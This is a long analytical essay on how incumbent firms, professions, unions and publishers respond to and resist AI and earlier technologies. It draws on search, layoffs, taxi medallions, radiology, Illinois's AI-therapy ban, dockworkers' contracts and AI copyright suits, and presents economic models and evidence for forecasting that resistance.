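OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. Within days Paul Buchheit, the creator of Gmail, wrote on Twitter that Google might be "only a year or two away from total disruption". Buchheit expected AI to eliminate the search results page, where Google made most of its money, and thought that Google couldn't fully use AI without destroying its most valuable business, which is Arrow's argument applied to one company. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its Bing search engine, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told the *Financial Times* that the gross margin on search would fall forever. That May, Bill Gates predicted that people with a good AI assistant would never visit a search site again.

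Google's earlier conduct fitted the argument. Its researchers published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and in 2021 it demonstrated a chatbot, LaMDA, but didn't release it. Google also worried about false and offensive answers, so protecting its advertising profits wasn't its only reason to wait. After ChatGPT came out, waiting no longer protected those profits. Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, to the public in March 2023 and began testing AI answers in search in May. In May 2024 it gave all its US users AI Overviews, short written answers above the usual links. A year later it added AI Mode, which works like a chatbot.

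Google also had strong complementary assets. Billions of people used its search engine, advertisers already had accounts with it, and it paid Apple about $20 billion in 2022 to be the default search engine on iPhones and other devices. By July 2025, AI Overviews had two billion monthly users, most of whom had just kept using Google.

Google's search revenue rose from $162 billion in 2022 to about $225 billion in 2025, its latest full year, by which time Buchheit's deadline had passed. Nadella's prediction is harder to check because Google doesn't publish a gross margin for search. The operating margin of the division that includes search and YouTube rose from about a third in 2022 to about 40% in 2024. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, nearly tripled its capital spending between 2022 and 2025, to about $91 billion, and will record much of that as an expense in later years.

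The evidence on use is more mixed. Apple executive Eddy Cue testified in May 2025 that searches in Apple's browser had fallen for the first time in April, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total queries were still growing, including those from Apple devices. It later called the last quarter of 2025 its busiest ever for search, though that included use of its AI features.

ChatGPT reached 800 million weekly users by October 2025. The forecasters correctly predicted that it would succeed, but they wrongly assumed that Google would lose the people who used it. Much of ChatGPT's growth took nothing from search, because people also use it to draft letters and write code, which they never did with a search engine. Google's search business could still decline after three years of growth, particularly if AI agents start to do people's shopping for them.

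Some of the loss has shifted to the websites Google links to. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025 and found that they clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of searches that produced an AI summary and 15% of those that didn't. Some of the gap may reflect the kind of question that triggers a summary. A forecaster who asked only whether Google would survive would have missed the damage to publishers.

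### When the firm survives and its workers don't

In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of their jobs unnecessary. Salesforce had already replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models why firms might keep replacing workers with AI even if it leaves them all worse off.

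Suppose seven identical firms share a market. A worker costs 100 and AI does the same job for 30, so replacing one worker saves 70. The worker recovers 30 from a new job or benefits and would have spent half of the remaining 70 on the industry's products, so each replacement reduces the industry's sales by 35. The seven firms share that loss equally, so the firm that replaced the worker loses only 5 in sales.

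If the cost of fitting AI into the work rises steadily from 0 for the easiest job to automate to 100 for the hardest, each firm automates 65% of its jobs, stopping when that cost reaches 65. If the firms could make a binding agreement, they would stop at 35%. These proportions come from one of the paper's illustrations, and the results follow from its equations.

| | Jobs automated | Change in profit per original job | Workers' income (100 before) |
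|---|---|---|---|
| All seven firms hold back | 35% | +6.1 | 75.5 |
| Each firm does what suits it | 65% | +1.6 | 54.5 |
| One firm refuses, six automate 65% | None at that firm | −19.5 at that firm | 61 |

The last row shows why holding back doesn't work for a single firm. It loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs and saves nothing itself. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it bears the whole loss, and the gap between that and what competing firms do widens as the number of firms grows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only a tax on each automated task, 30 in this example, would fully close the gap. They find a universal basic income would help workers but wouldn't change what firms do, because firms would still save just as much by replacing each worker.

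The Citrini essay described a similar loop in words, and the equations make its assumptions easier to check. The basic model assumes one industry, one period, identical firms, fixed wages, and owners who spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax several of these assumptions and find that the gap usually narrows but doesn't close. For example, if owners spent half their profits on the industry's products, firms in the illustration would still automate 61% of jobs.

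A more serious weakness is that no real industry receives half of its own workers' spending. That share is more plausible if the industry stands for the whole economy, but then a central bank could cut interest rates and a government could spend more when layoffs reduced demand, and the model includes neither response. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that modeling a single industry understates the problem, since layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all the others. They are right about that spillover, but it doesn't make up for leaving out the policy responses.

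The result also depends on how much income displaced workers recover. If they moved into better-paid jobs, the result would reverse and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely, because displaced workers have usually suffered large and lasting losses. They accept that layoffs haven't yet reached the scale at which the trap would show up in the data, and they describe the trap as a vulnerability rather than a current crisis.

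US figures up to November 2026 support that caution. Unemployment was 4.0%, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (2026). Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies had attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers typically lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month in total. Goldman also estimated that construction jobs tied to data centres were 319,000 above trend, though these jobs may not last or suit the people who were laid off.

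The layoff count could be too high or too low. Some companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Others shrink their staff by not replacing people who leave, which no layoff count includes. If ten of the agency's translators retire and it hires nobody, it will have cut a third of its translators without a layoff. A forecaster who wants to know whether adoption is displacing workers should therefore track headcount and new hires at the firms that have adopted AI.

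## Estimating resistance through law and lobbying

If the translation agency can't match AI on price and is slow to adopt it, the owner can still try to change the rules, for example by lobbying for a law that requires a certified human to sign official documents.

Governments can slow an entrant with licences that limit who may sell, or with safety rules that require insurance or equipment only the incumbent has. They can also raise the entrant's costs through taxes and compulsory bonds, or ban it from the market. A court can order an entrant to stop while it hears a case, so an incumbent that eventually loses may still gain a year or two without that competitor.

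Incumbents have used law and lobbying to resist new technology for centuries. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) mentions an edict of 1299 that forbade Florence's bankers to use Arabic numerals, and a guild of scribes that delayed printing in Paris by 20 years. Its list collects cases where somebody resisted, so forecasters can't use it to estimate how often resistance works.

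The economist George Stigler explained that industries seek regulation because the state alone has "the power to coerce", as ProMarket quotes him, and an industry that can direct this power at its rivals will earn more. Voters often don't object, even though they pay for it.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that 2,000 certified translators would each lose $15,000 a year to AI, while 500,000 people would each save $100. The public would gain $50 million and the translators would lose $30 million. But few people will write to a legislator over $100, and those who don't will still get the saving if others win it. A translator might pay $1,000 to fight the change, and if all of them did, the campaign would have $2 million. The translators probably also belong to an association that has their addresses and collects their dues.

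This advantage shrinks if the entrant is a single large company. An AI firm that expected to earn $20 million a year from these documents would have more at stake than any individual translator and would not have to coordinate with others.

### Losing income and losing power

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Political Losers as a Barrier to Economic Development*, doubt that lost income explains who blocks technology. Many threatened groups failed to stop it, including the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that a group strong enough to ban a technology could instead allow it and tax it, but may block it because it could lose its power, and nobody can credibly promise to compensate a group that can no longer enforce the promise.

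In their model, a monopolist controls the government and can block a better rival. It will do so if

(q − s) × T + Π − s × R > C

where T is what the monopolist gains from being in power, Π is its profit from the old technology, R is the tax it could collect from the rival, and C is the cost of blocking. Its chance of staying in power is q if it blocks the rival and s if it doesn't.

Let T be 100, Π 40, R 60 and C 10. If the monopolist is sure to stay in power either way, the left side is 40 − 60 = −20, which is less than C, so the monopolist admits the rival and collects the tax, even though it loses its business. If admitting the rival would cut its chance of staying in power from 90% to 50%, the left side is 40 + 40 − 30 = 50, which is more than C, so it blocks the rival.

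Acemoglu and Robinson compare landowners across nineteenth-century Europe, who stood to lose income from industrialisation almost everywhere. Those in Britain and Germany expected to keep their political power and put up little resistance, while those in Russia and Austria-Hungary feared losing it and opposed industry and railways. In 1850 Britain had 9,797 km of track and the Russian empire had 501 km. Acemoglu and Robinson call their explanation speculative, and Russia's poverty would have held back its railways in any case.

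A later version of the theory, *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (2006), adds that rulers with an intermediate level of political security are the most likely to block change, because they have some protection but fear that change will remove it. Rulers who feel secure can risk change, and rulers who face strong competition need it to stay popular.

The theory is about national rulers and applies to professions only by analogy, but it suggests that a forecaster should separate workers who would lose fees from institutions that would lose authority. A tax on AI wouldn't restore the authority of a licensing board whose approval nobody needs any more. The argument about taxing is weaker for ordinary trades. Translators, for example, may have enough influence to get a signature rule, which costs the government almost nothing, but not enough to get a yearly payment from the budget.

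### Twenty technologies in 23 countries

In a fuller draft of *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2006) tried to measure how much lobbying matters in general. They used data on the spread of 20 technologies, from ring spindles to mobile phones, in 23 rich countries between 1788 and 2001.

Comin and Hobijn had no record of lobbying over the period they studied, so they had to infer it. Some political institutions should make lobbying cheaper, but the same institutions might slow all technologies for other reasons. They therefore compared technologies that had a close predecessor with those that didn't. The Bessemer process had no close predecessor, since it made five tons of steel in half an hour, when the old method took two weeks to make 50 pounds. No lobby could have kept out such a gain for long. But steamships were only 20% faster than the best sailing ships as late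 as 1893, so a modest barrier might have kept customers with sail. If lobbying matters, institutions that make it cheaper should slow steamships more than Bessemer steel.

The regressions use four measures of institutions. One rates a legislature's independence from 0 to 3, on the theory that unaccountable legislators can sell protection more easily. Two others rate the effectiveness of the courts and the level of democracy, each from 0 to 10, and the fourth records whether the country is under military rule. The regressions also control for income, schooling, electricity production, and each technology's usual level in each period.

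| Institution | Effect on technologies without a close predecessor | Additional effect where there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Independent legislature, per point | No clear effect | −0.32 |
| Military rule | No clear effect | −1.00 |
| Democracy, per point | −0.11 | +0.13 |
| Effective courts, per point | No clear effect | +0.07 |

All four figures in the last column are statistically significant and have the predicted sign. Telephone use is measured in logarithms, so the estimates imply that military rule roughly halved it, other things being equal.

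The result for democracy is weaker than it looks. The two figures sum to +0.02, so democracies adopted technologies with close predecessors at about the same rate as other countries. The difference appears because democracies were slower to adopt those without close predecessors, which the theory doesn't explain.

Comin and Hobijn say that lobbying accounts for half of the variation in how far technologies with close predecessors spread, after allowing for the usual level. This is probably too high, because their whole regression explains only 24% of the variation. They get half by comparing a "dispersion" of 0.46 with a variance of 0.9. If 0.46 is a standard deviation, it has to be squared first, and the share falls to about 24%, which is still a lot for one cause.

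The study can't rule out other reasons why the same institutions would slow the same technologies. One obvious reason is that governments often owned the old technology. Comin and Hobijn mention that Japan's Ministry of Railways planned in 1930 to control buses and trucks to protect its own trains, and it didn't need lobbyists to persuade it. Japan is also one of their main examples. It had caught up with France in telephones per person by the early 1930s, then fell behind under military rule and didn't catch up again until 1960. Domestic producers had lobbied for limits on foreign investment, but the war Japan fought and lost during those years may also have contributed to the delay.

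Some of the measurements are rough too. The ratings of courts date from 1980 to 1983, though the technologies go back two centuries. Comin and Hobijn class the telephone as a close successor to the telegraph because both took about as long to dispatch trains and news, which ignores the value of being able to talk to someone without leaving home. When they relied only on changes within each country over time, the effects of democracy and military rule fell by about half and lost statistical significance, while the effect of the legislature persisted.

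The published 2009 version also concludes that lobbies are an important barrier. Politics seems to slow some technologies more than others, especially those with only a small advantage. The study can't show whether politics can block a technology permanently, because its model assumes that the new technology always prevails eventually.

### Krol's prediction

Krol (2015), in *Do Governments Impede Transportation Innovation?*, uses this research to predict that governments are likely to put up barriers when a new technology's advantage is modest and lobbying is cheap. Krol also predicts that the barriers work best early, before customers get used to the product and its price falls, and illustrates the argument with two threats to city transport a century apart. Krol wrote the paper for the Mercatus Center, which generally favours lighter regulation.

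In 1914 some car owners in Los Angeles began picking up passengers along the streetcar routes for the same five-cent fare. People called the cars jitneys, slang for a nickel. They were faster than streetcars, everyone got a seat, and drivers often went a little out of their way to drop someone off. The idea spread across the country within months, helped by a recession that had left many car owners without work. In Detroit and a few other cities, jitneys took as many as half of the streetcars' rush-hour passengers on the routes where they competed, according to Saltzman and Solomon's *Jitney Operations in the United States*.

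The streetcar companies, which ran most city transport under monopoly franchises, asked city governments for help. By the end of 1915, 125 of 175 cities had passed laws against jitneys. These laws commonly required a licence, an expensive liability bond, and fixed routes and schedules. Cities also charged jitneys more tax than the streetcar companies paid and kept them out of the busiest downtown streets. By 1917 the jitney industry had almost disappeared.

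Streetcar companies could spend little on lobbying because the cities had their own reasons to help. The companies maintained roads, funded street lighting and paid taxes, and officials doubted that they could get the same from thousands of separate drivers. The drivers were hard to organise because they joined and left the business all the time.

The law wasn't the only cause of the jitneys' decline. Many drivers forgot to allow for wear on their cars and couldn't afford to replace them. Parts and fuel were also scarce around the time the US entered the First World War. But jitneys survived where the rules were weak. In Jersey City, a powerful mayor, Frank Hague, kept the local streetcar company from getting the ordinances it wanted, and the jitneys there grew into small bus lines.

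After the streetcar companies defeated the jitney drivers, they turned to buses themselves, running 370 in 1922 and 8,277 in 1927. Over the following decades, buses replaced nearly all of the country's streetcars. Some firms survived by adopting the technology they had fought, though they were also losing passengers to car ownership. A forecaster in 1915 who correctly expected the law to stop jitneys would still have been wrong to conclude that streetcars were safe.

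### Taxi licences and ride-hailing

New York has limited the number of its yellow taxis since 1937. Each taxi needs a licence called a medallion, which the owner can sell. Because the city issued hardly any new ones for decades, medallions became valuable, and many drivers borrowed heavily to buy one. Between November 2013 and March 2014 the city auctioned 400 more, raising about $359 million.

By then Uber had arrived, and other ride-hailing apps followed. Only medallion cabs could pick up people who hailed them on the street in the centre of Manhattan or at the airports, but this rule didn't cover rides arranged in advance, which included those ordered through an app. The companies could operate under existing rules for hired cars, which didn't limit their number. Taxi owners therefore needed a new law to stop them, whereas the streetcar companies had faced drivers who had no legal category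 of their own.

In 2015 New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, and the City Council tried to cap the number of hired cars, then about 60,000. Uber fought back by adding a "de Blasio" view to its app, which showed riders the long waits it said the cap would cause, and the attempt failed. By March 2018 there were about 130,000 cars. That year the council paused new licences, and the city has kept reviewing the limit since, most recently in a report from the New York City Taxi and Limousine Commission (2026).

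| Date | Average medallion price | Event |
|---|---|---|
| February 2014 | $863,742 | One of the last city auctions, for single medallions |
| January 2018 | $188,796 | Months before the limit on hired cars |
| November 2019 | $164,518 | Over a year after the limit |
| May 2021 | $79,106 | Low point, during the pandemic |
| May 2022 | $137,330 | After a deal on drivers' debts |

(The first three prices come from the Taxi Medallion Task Force (2020), a panel that the city appointed, and the last two from Chauffeur Driven's *Rising Medallions Could Be Good News for All NYC Transportation*. They cover slightly different kinds of sale.)

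New York taxi medallion prices were still low in late 2025, at about $115,000 (AutoMarketplace, 2025, *NYC Taxi Medallion Prices Climb 24%*). The limit on hired cars stopped their number from growing, but it left the existing cars on the road and came after most of the damage.

Ride-hailing doesn't explain the whole fall in medallion prices. Yellow taxis made 39% fewer trips a day in early 2018 than in 2014, while the price of a medallion fell by about 78%. Some of the difference is normal, because costs such as fuel and insurance don't shrink much when fares do, and buyers expected business to get worse. But the Task Force also blames speculation and reckless lending. One driver who earned about $30,000 a year had signed a loan in 2014 that required him to pay $1.7 million. A forecaster who treated the 2014 price as the value of taxi owners' protection would have overestimated that value.

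Owners and drivers had different interests. A driver who leased a cab could switch to an app, especially after the city created a single licence for both kinds of driving in 2016. Drivers who had bought a medallion on credit couldn't switch as easily, and more than 950 owners went bankrupt. In November 2021, after a two-week hunger strike, the city and the biggest lender agreed to cap these debts at $170,000, but many drivers owed over $500,000, according to the Brooklyn Eagle (2025). This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that groups with little power are more likely to get compensation than to block a technology, though the compensation came years late.

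### How well the prediction held up

In June 2015, Krol thought that taxi companies had a good chance of slowing ride-hailing because they had old ties to city officials and a lot of money at stake. Their most important attempt in New York failed within weeks, even though the city government had a financial reason to side with the owners, since it was hoping to sell more medallions.

Krol could reply that ride-hailing's advantage turned out to be large, but it's hard to judge how large an advantage is without looking at who won. Krol counts the jitney's advantage as small because it mostly helped young people and businessmen near the centre, yet jitneys took half the passengers on some routes. A forecaster has to estimate the advantage before the outcome is known, for instance by measuring the share of customers who switch when both products are available.

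The two cases differ more clearly in how well the entrants could fight back. Jitney drivers were thousands of individuals, many of them between jobs. Uber was worth more than $40 billion by the end of 2014 and could reach its customers through their phones. Krol's prediction includes only the incumbent's cost of lobbying, and should also include the entrant's. This matters for AI because professions and publishers face some of the richest companies in the world.

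Two cases are limited evidence, and ride-hailing didn't win everywhere. Denmark passed a law that required taxi meters and seat sensors, and Uber left in 2017, then returned in 2025 by working with a Danish taxi company. Virginia banned Uber and Lyft in 2014, backed down the same summer after customers complained, and legalised both in early 2015.

### What to look up for a new case

An estimate of resistance can start with what the incumbents' licence covers. A taxi medallion covered hailing a cab on the street, so an entrant could sell the same journey without one. A rule is much harder to get around when it reserves the result itself, such as a valid court transcript, for the licence holder. It also helps to know how many people hold the licence and whether they have borrowed against it, since debt gives them a stronger reason to fight but less money to do it with.

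A forecaster can then find out who votes on the rule and what they get from the incumbent. Streetcar companies paid for street lights, and a licensing board may consist largely of members of the profession. The entrant may also be able to appeal to a higher authority. In 2016, voters in Austin, Texas, kept a rule requiring ride-hailing drivers to be fingerprinted, and Uber and Lyft left the city. A year later the state legislature overrode the rule, and the companies came back. A forecaster who had looked only at the city would have expected the rule to last.

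The last step is to compare how fast the entrant is gaining users with how long the rule would take to pass. New York was licensing about 2,000 more hired cars a month in early 2018, and at that rate a two-year legal process would have let in another 48,000. How often people use the product matters as well as how many do. A weekly rider will notice a ban at once and may complain to a council member, but someone who needs a certified translation of a birth certificate once in twenty years won't know that it could have been cheaper. The agency's trade association therefore has a better chance of keeping AI out of official documents than out of the routine business documents that its clients send every week.

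## How professions, unions, publishers and platforms are resisting AI

Radiologists, therapists, dockworkers, authors and online retailers, like translators, have tried to protect themselves from AI, using licences, contracts, lawsuits and technical blocks. Forecasters want to know how much these measures reduce AI use. Nobody can observe that directly, so the best evidence usually comes from comparing places or products that a restriction covers with similar ones that it doesn't.

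If a profession opposes AI because AI makes mistakes, its opposition should fade as the technology improves, but if it is protecting its income, better AI should make it fight harder. Many groups have both motives.

### Radiologists, ten years after Hinton's forecast

In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies modern AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*, Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would outperform them within five years, or ten at most, a deadline that has now passed.

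The number of radiologists enrolled to treat patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older people, rose 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, according to Imaging Technology News (2024). An economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed put the growth over the past decade at about 10%. The two figures cover different years and may count different people, but neither shows a decline. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and in May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs.

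Part of the forecast came true. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* recounts that in 2017 a model called CheXNet detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists, and that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than 700 AI models for radiology. Hinton has since said that his prediction was only about image analysis. But his advice to stop training radiologists made sense only if hospitals would stop hiring them, and that depends on much more than image analysis.

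Mousa offers several explanations unrelated to lobbying. A model's accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points on scans from a hospital it wasn't trained on. Most models look for one condition in one type of scan. A 2012 study found that radiologists in three hospitals spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. Radiologists who work remotely and read scans all day are presumably more exposed to automation. Demand also grows when scanning gets quicker. After US hospitals replaced film with digital images, scans per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008.

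AI also faces legal obstacles. The FDA requires much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor than for software that assists one. Malpractice insurers often refuse to cover a diagnosis that no physician has reviewed. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a radiology study only if a licensed physician does the final read. Some of these rules would exist even if radiologists had never lobbied, since insurers have their own reasons to worry about an algorithm that makes the same mistake in a thousand patients.

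In June 2020, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America wrote to the FDA to ask it to hold off on autonomous AI. Their leaders argued that scanners and procedures varied too much between hospitals, and that nobody had a reliable way to check that an algorithm kept working over time. Safe replacement of physicians was "a long way off", according to Radiology Business.

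Ridley reports in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI* that the societies objected to software that would identify normal scans without a radiologist, but welcomed autonomous software that would look for osteoporosis or emphysema in patients scanned for other reasons. The difference is revealing because only the first kind takes away reports that radiologists bill for. The societies also wanted the FDA to wait until supervised AI had spread further.

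There is also evidence for the safety motive. The drops in accuracy that Mousa describes suggest that the societies' worry about differences between hospitals was justified. ACR's *Radiology Societies Urge HHS to Reject Proposed Deregulation of Specific AI Software* (2021) records that in March 2021 the societies opposed a government proposal to permanently exempt some devices, including AI that helps radiologists detect disease, from the FDA's usual review before sale. Such software saves radiologists time without reducing their fees, so a group that cared only about income would have had little reason to object.

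### Why better AI can meet more opposition

*When Better Artificial Intelligence Widens the Adoption Gap in Health Care* (Fooken, Kalay and Uyanik, 2026) models how a profession could support AI at first and oppose it later. In the US, a radiology practice typically earns a fee for each report. AI that measures a tumour saves the radiologist time while the practice still collects the fee, but the practice loses the fee if AI interprets the whole scan without a radiologist. AI can help with a report before it can produce one alone, so improvements in AI benefit the practice at first and later hurt it.

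The practice's gain per scan is

s = B − θx

where B is the saving from assistance, x is the share of reports that AI replaces, and θ is the profit on a report. Suppose that assistance saves $25 a report and each report earns $50, which are the proportions in the paper's own example. For 100 scans, the practice's position changes like this as AI improves:

| AI capability | Reports AI helps with | Reports AI replaces | Change in the practice's profit |
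|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 16 | 2 | +$300 |
| Moderate | 50 | 16 | +$450 |
| High | 84 | 50 | −$400 |
| Very high | 98 | 84 | −$1,750 |

(The practice runs the AI service in this model, so it keeps the $25 saving even on the reports that AI replaces.)

Suppose an insurer decides how many scans to hand over to AI and gives the practice's profits as much weight as patients' benefits. It will stop when handing over the next scan would benefit patients by as much as it would cost the practice. That amount is $4 in the third row and $17.50 in the fourth, so the benefit that patients miss on the next scan grows as AI improves.

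The insurer could also win the practice's support by paying for AI while still requiring a radiologist's report, even on some scans where patients wouldn't choose to pay for one. AI then spreads more widely, but patients pay for reports that aren't worth their cost. A forecaster who counted only how many hospitals had adopted AI might wrongly conclude from its rapid spread that radiologists were losing work.

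Fooken and colleagues collected no new data and say they aren't attributing motives to anyone. Their model also holds fees fixed as AI improves, which seems unlikely over a decade. They do cite research suggesting that doctors have the necessary influence. Physician groups' political spending affects state laws on what other health workers may do, and specialties closer to Medicare's fee-advisory committee get higher prices.

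Mammography fits the early part of the model quite well. In 2001 Medicare began paying extra when a radiologist used computer-aided detection, an early kind of diagnostic software, and by 2010 about 74% of US mammograms involved it. But Mousa reports that in a study of 43 clinics, those that adopted the software did 20% more biopsies and did not find more cancer. Doctors embraced a tool that earned them extra money and did little for patients, though they may also have believed the early trials, which had looked good.

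The most useful prediction is that doctors who earn a fee per report will oppose autonomous AI more strongly than doctors on a salary. Denmark would be a good place to test this, because hospital doctors there are salaried and researchers have already studied AI that reports normal chest X-rays. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups' opposition directly.

A dispute in New York suggests that doctors don't resist AI only to protect their fees. Mitchell Katz, who runs the city's public hospitals, said in March 2026 that the hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI if they took on the regulatory challenge, according to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*. His motive was partly cost, since radiologists have become more expensive. In April, Doctors Council (2026), a union with members in those hospitals, called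 on management to "value healers over algorithms". AuntMinnie's *ARRS* reports that Los Angeles County's radiology director, Jack Brunner, called Katz's suggestion unrealistic and unhelpful. Doctors in public hospitals generally draw salaries, so they wouldn't lose a fee on each scan, but they could lose their jobs.

The societies' opposition has had much less effect on AI that assists radiologists. By one 2024 estimate, 48% of radiologists used AI in their practice. Autonomous reading remains very rare, and the best-known exception is outside radiology. Medicare pays for an AI exam that checks diabetics for eye disease without a physician's review. If the exam mostly reaches patients who would otherwise go unscreened, as Fooken and colleagues suggest it might, eye doctors lose little from it.

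The profession is now trying to set the terms on which hospitals use AI. On December 1, 2026, the ACR launched an accreditation program for radiology facilities that use AI, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026). The program could improve safety, and it could also give radiologists more control. Forecasters should watch whether insurers start to require the accreditation. Medicare set a precedent in 2012, when it began requiring accreditation from the outpatient centres it pays for CT and MRI scans. The ACR is one of the accrediting bodies.

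AI could still displace radiologists in the long run. According to ACR, the profession's research institute projects that the number of radiologists will grow by 20.9% by 2055 and demand for scans by 17% to 25%, depending on the type. The projection assumes that a scan in 2055 will take about as much of a radiologist's time as it does now. If insurers began paying for AI to read normal scans without a radiologist, the projected shortage could disappear quickly.

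### Illinois bans AI therapy

Therapists have obtained more direct legal protection in Illinois, which passed the Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act in August 2025. The law prohibits anyone from using AI to provide therapy or make therapeutic decisions, though licensed therapists may still use it for paperwork and some other support. Violators can be fined up to $10,000, according to the state's regulator of professions (IDFPR, 2025).

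Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* gives consumer protection as its purpose. The concern was real, as some people had reported delusions after long conversations with chatbots. But the regulator's announcement, IDFPR's *Gov Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025), also listed protecting the jobs of the state's therapists among the benefits. Governments are rarely so open about this motive. The Illinois branch of the National Association of Social Workers called the law a win for public protection and "professional integrity".

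The bill passed unanimously. Its opponents were weak, like the jitney drivers a century earlier, because the companies selling AI therapy were mostly small start-ups and the people who might have benefited from cheap therapy were not organised. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* noted that more people were experimenting with AI for mental health while the country faced a shortage of therapists. Rinehart (2025), in *Illinois Bans AI Therapy. Questions about Enforcement Remain*, compared the law to a sign saying that only humans need apply for therapy jobs.

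The law immediately led at least one AI therapy app, Ash, to block users in Illinois, according to The Express Tribune. Wellness apps such as Calm remained legal. General chatbots are much harder to police than companies that advertise therapy, because anyone in Illinois can still open ChatGPT and start a conversation that turns into something like therapy.

The Illinois law probably had more effect on which AI people talk to than on whether they talk to one. It may even have moved some users from an app designed for mental health to one that wasn't. It protects therapists well against an employer or insurer that wants to replace them with a licensed-looking AI service, but does much less about clients who never book an appointment. Comparing bookings and waiting lists in Illinois with those in neighbouring states would show whether therapists are losing work better than counting banned apps,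 which would miss clients who moved to a general chatbot.

The translation agency would face a similar problem with a rule on official documents. That rule would be easier to enforce, because a court or immigration office can reject an unsigned translation, whereas nobody checks where a person got advice about a divorce.

### The dockworkers' contract

Unlike therapists, who needed a legislature, dockworkers could bargain directly because their employers lose a great deal of money when a port closes. On October 1, 2024, about 45,000 members of the International Longshoremen's Association went on strike at ports from Maine to Texas. They returned to work after three days with a promise of a 62% pay rise over six years, and the two sides agreed to settle the dispute over automation by January.

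The final contract runs until September 2030 and keeps an earlier ban on fully automated terminals. Employers may add semi-automated cranes, which stack containers with a person supervising remotely, but they must hire at least one more union worker for each crane they add.

Normally one person can supervise several cranes, but under that condition a terminal that buys four must employ four people, even if one could run them all. The top basic wage will reach $63 an hour by the end of the contract. At that rate, the three extra workers would cost about $380,000 a year in wages alone, assuming 2,000 hours each. Terminals therefore have little reason to buy the cranes to save on labour, though those short of land will still buy them to stack containers more densely.

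The union openly sought to protect jobs and pay, and Donald Trump, then president-elect, supported it. The employers argued that ports needed modern equipment to handle more cargo. The evidence for this is mixed. The US Government Accountability Office found in *Port Infrastructure* (2024) that the ten largest US container ports all used some automation already, with varied effects on performance.

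The West Coast provides a rough comparison. The union there accepted employers' right to automate in 2008, and the most automated terminals in the US are now in Los Angeles and Long Beach. Two 2022 studies reached different conclusions about the effect on jobs. One, for the employers, found that paid hours at two automated terminals had risen by 31.5% since 2015, faster than at other terminals nearby. The other, for the union, estimated that automation at the same two terminals had eliminated 572 full-time jobs a year. Both could be right, because an automated terminal may attract more ships and so need more hours in total, while using less labour for each container.

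The eastern contract has probably slowed automation, but it's impossible to tell from the comparison by how much. Land is especially scarce in Los Angeles, and building an automated terminal costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which few ports could justify even without a union. These cranes are also a much older and less flexible technology than today's AI. The contract covers dockside equipment and would do little to protect a shipping company's office staff.

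Truck drivers have had less success resisting automation. The Teamsters union persuaded California's legislature to pass bills in 2023 and 2024 that would have required a human in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both. In 2025 the company Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston. Unlike a port, which can't relocate to escape its union, a trucking start-up can choose to begin in Texas. Forecasters should therefore assume that displacement of drivers would start in the most permissive large state, and estimate how long the others could hold out.

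### Copyright suits and the price of training

Publishers and authors can use copyright to resist AI, but they mostly can't strike and no occupational licence protects them. AI developers have copied an enormous number of books and articles to train their models, and some copyright owners have sued. The best-known settlement so far required payment for past copying but left the AI product on the market.

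Three authors sued Anthropic in August 2024. The following June, Judge William Alsup ruled that training a model on books was fair use, a defence in US law that allows some copying without permission. But Anthropic had also downloaded more than seven million pirated books and kept them in a library, and he ruled that this wasn't fair use. He then let the authors sue on behalf of everyone whose books were involved.

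After that ruling Anthropic risked damages of between $750 and $150,000 for each work, the range US law sets for wilful infringement. For the roughly 482,000 books that ended up in the case, the total would have been between about $360 million and $72 billion. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. It didn't have to withdraw or retrain Claude.

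Though large for the authors, the sum was affordable for Anthropic, which had raised $13 billion from investors days earlier. Developers may pay far less in future, because Alsup's ruling allows them to buy a book, scan it and train on it, as Anthropic had already done with millions of printed books. At $20 a copy, the same 482,000 books would cost less than $10 million. The authors won money over how Anthropic had obtained the books, but the court ruled against them on training itself.

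Other judges may disagree. In the same week and district, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but he thought the authors suing the company had made the wrong arguments. He wrote that training without permission would often be illegal, because AI can flood the market with works that compete with the originals. If higher courts adopt this reasoning, training could become much more expensive.

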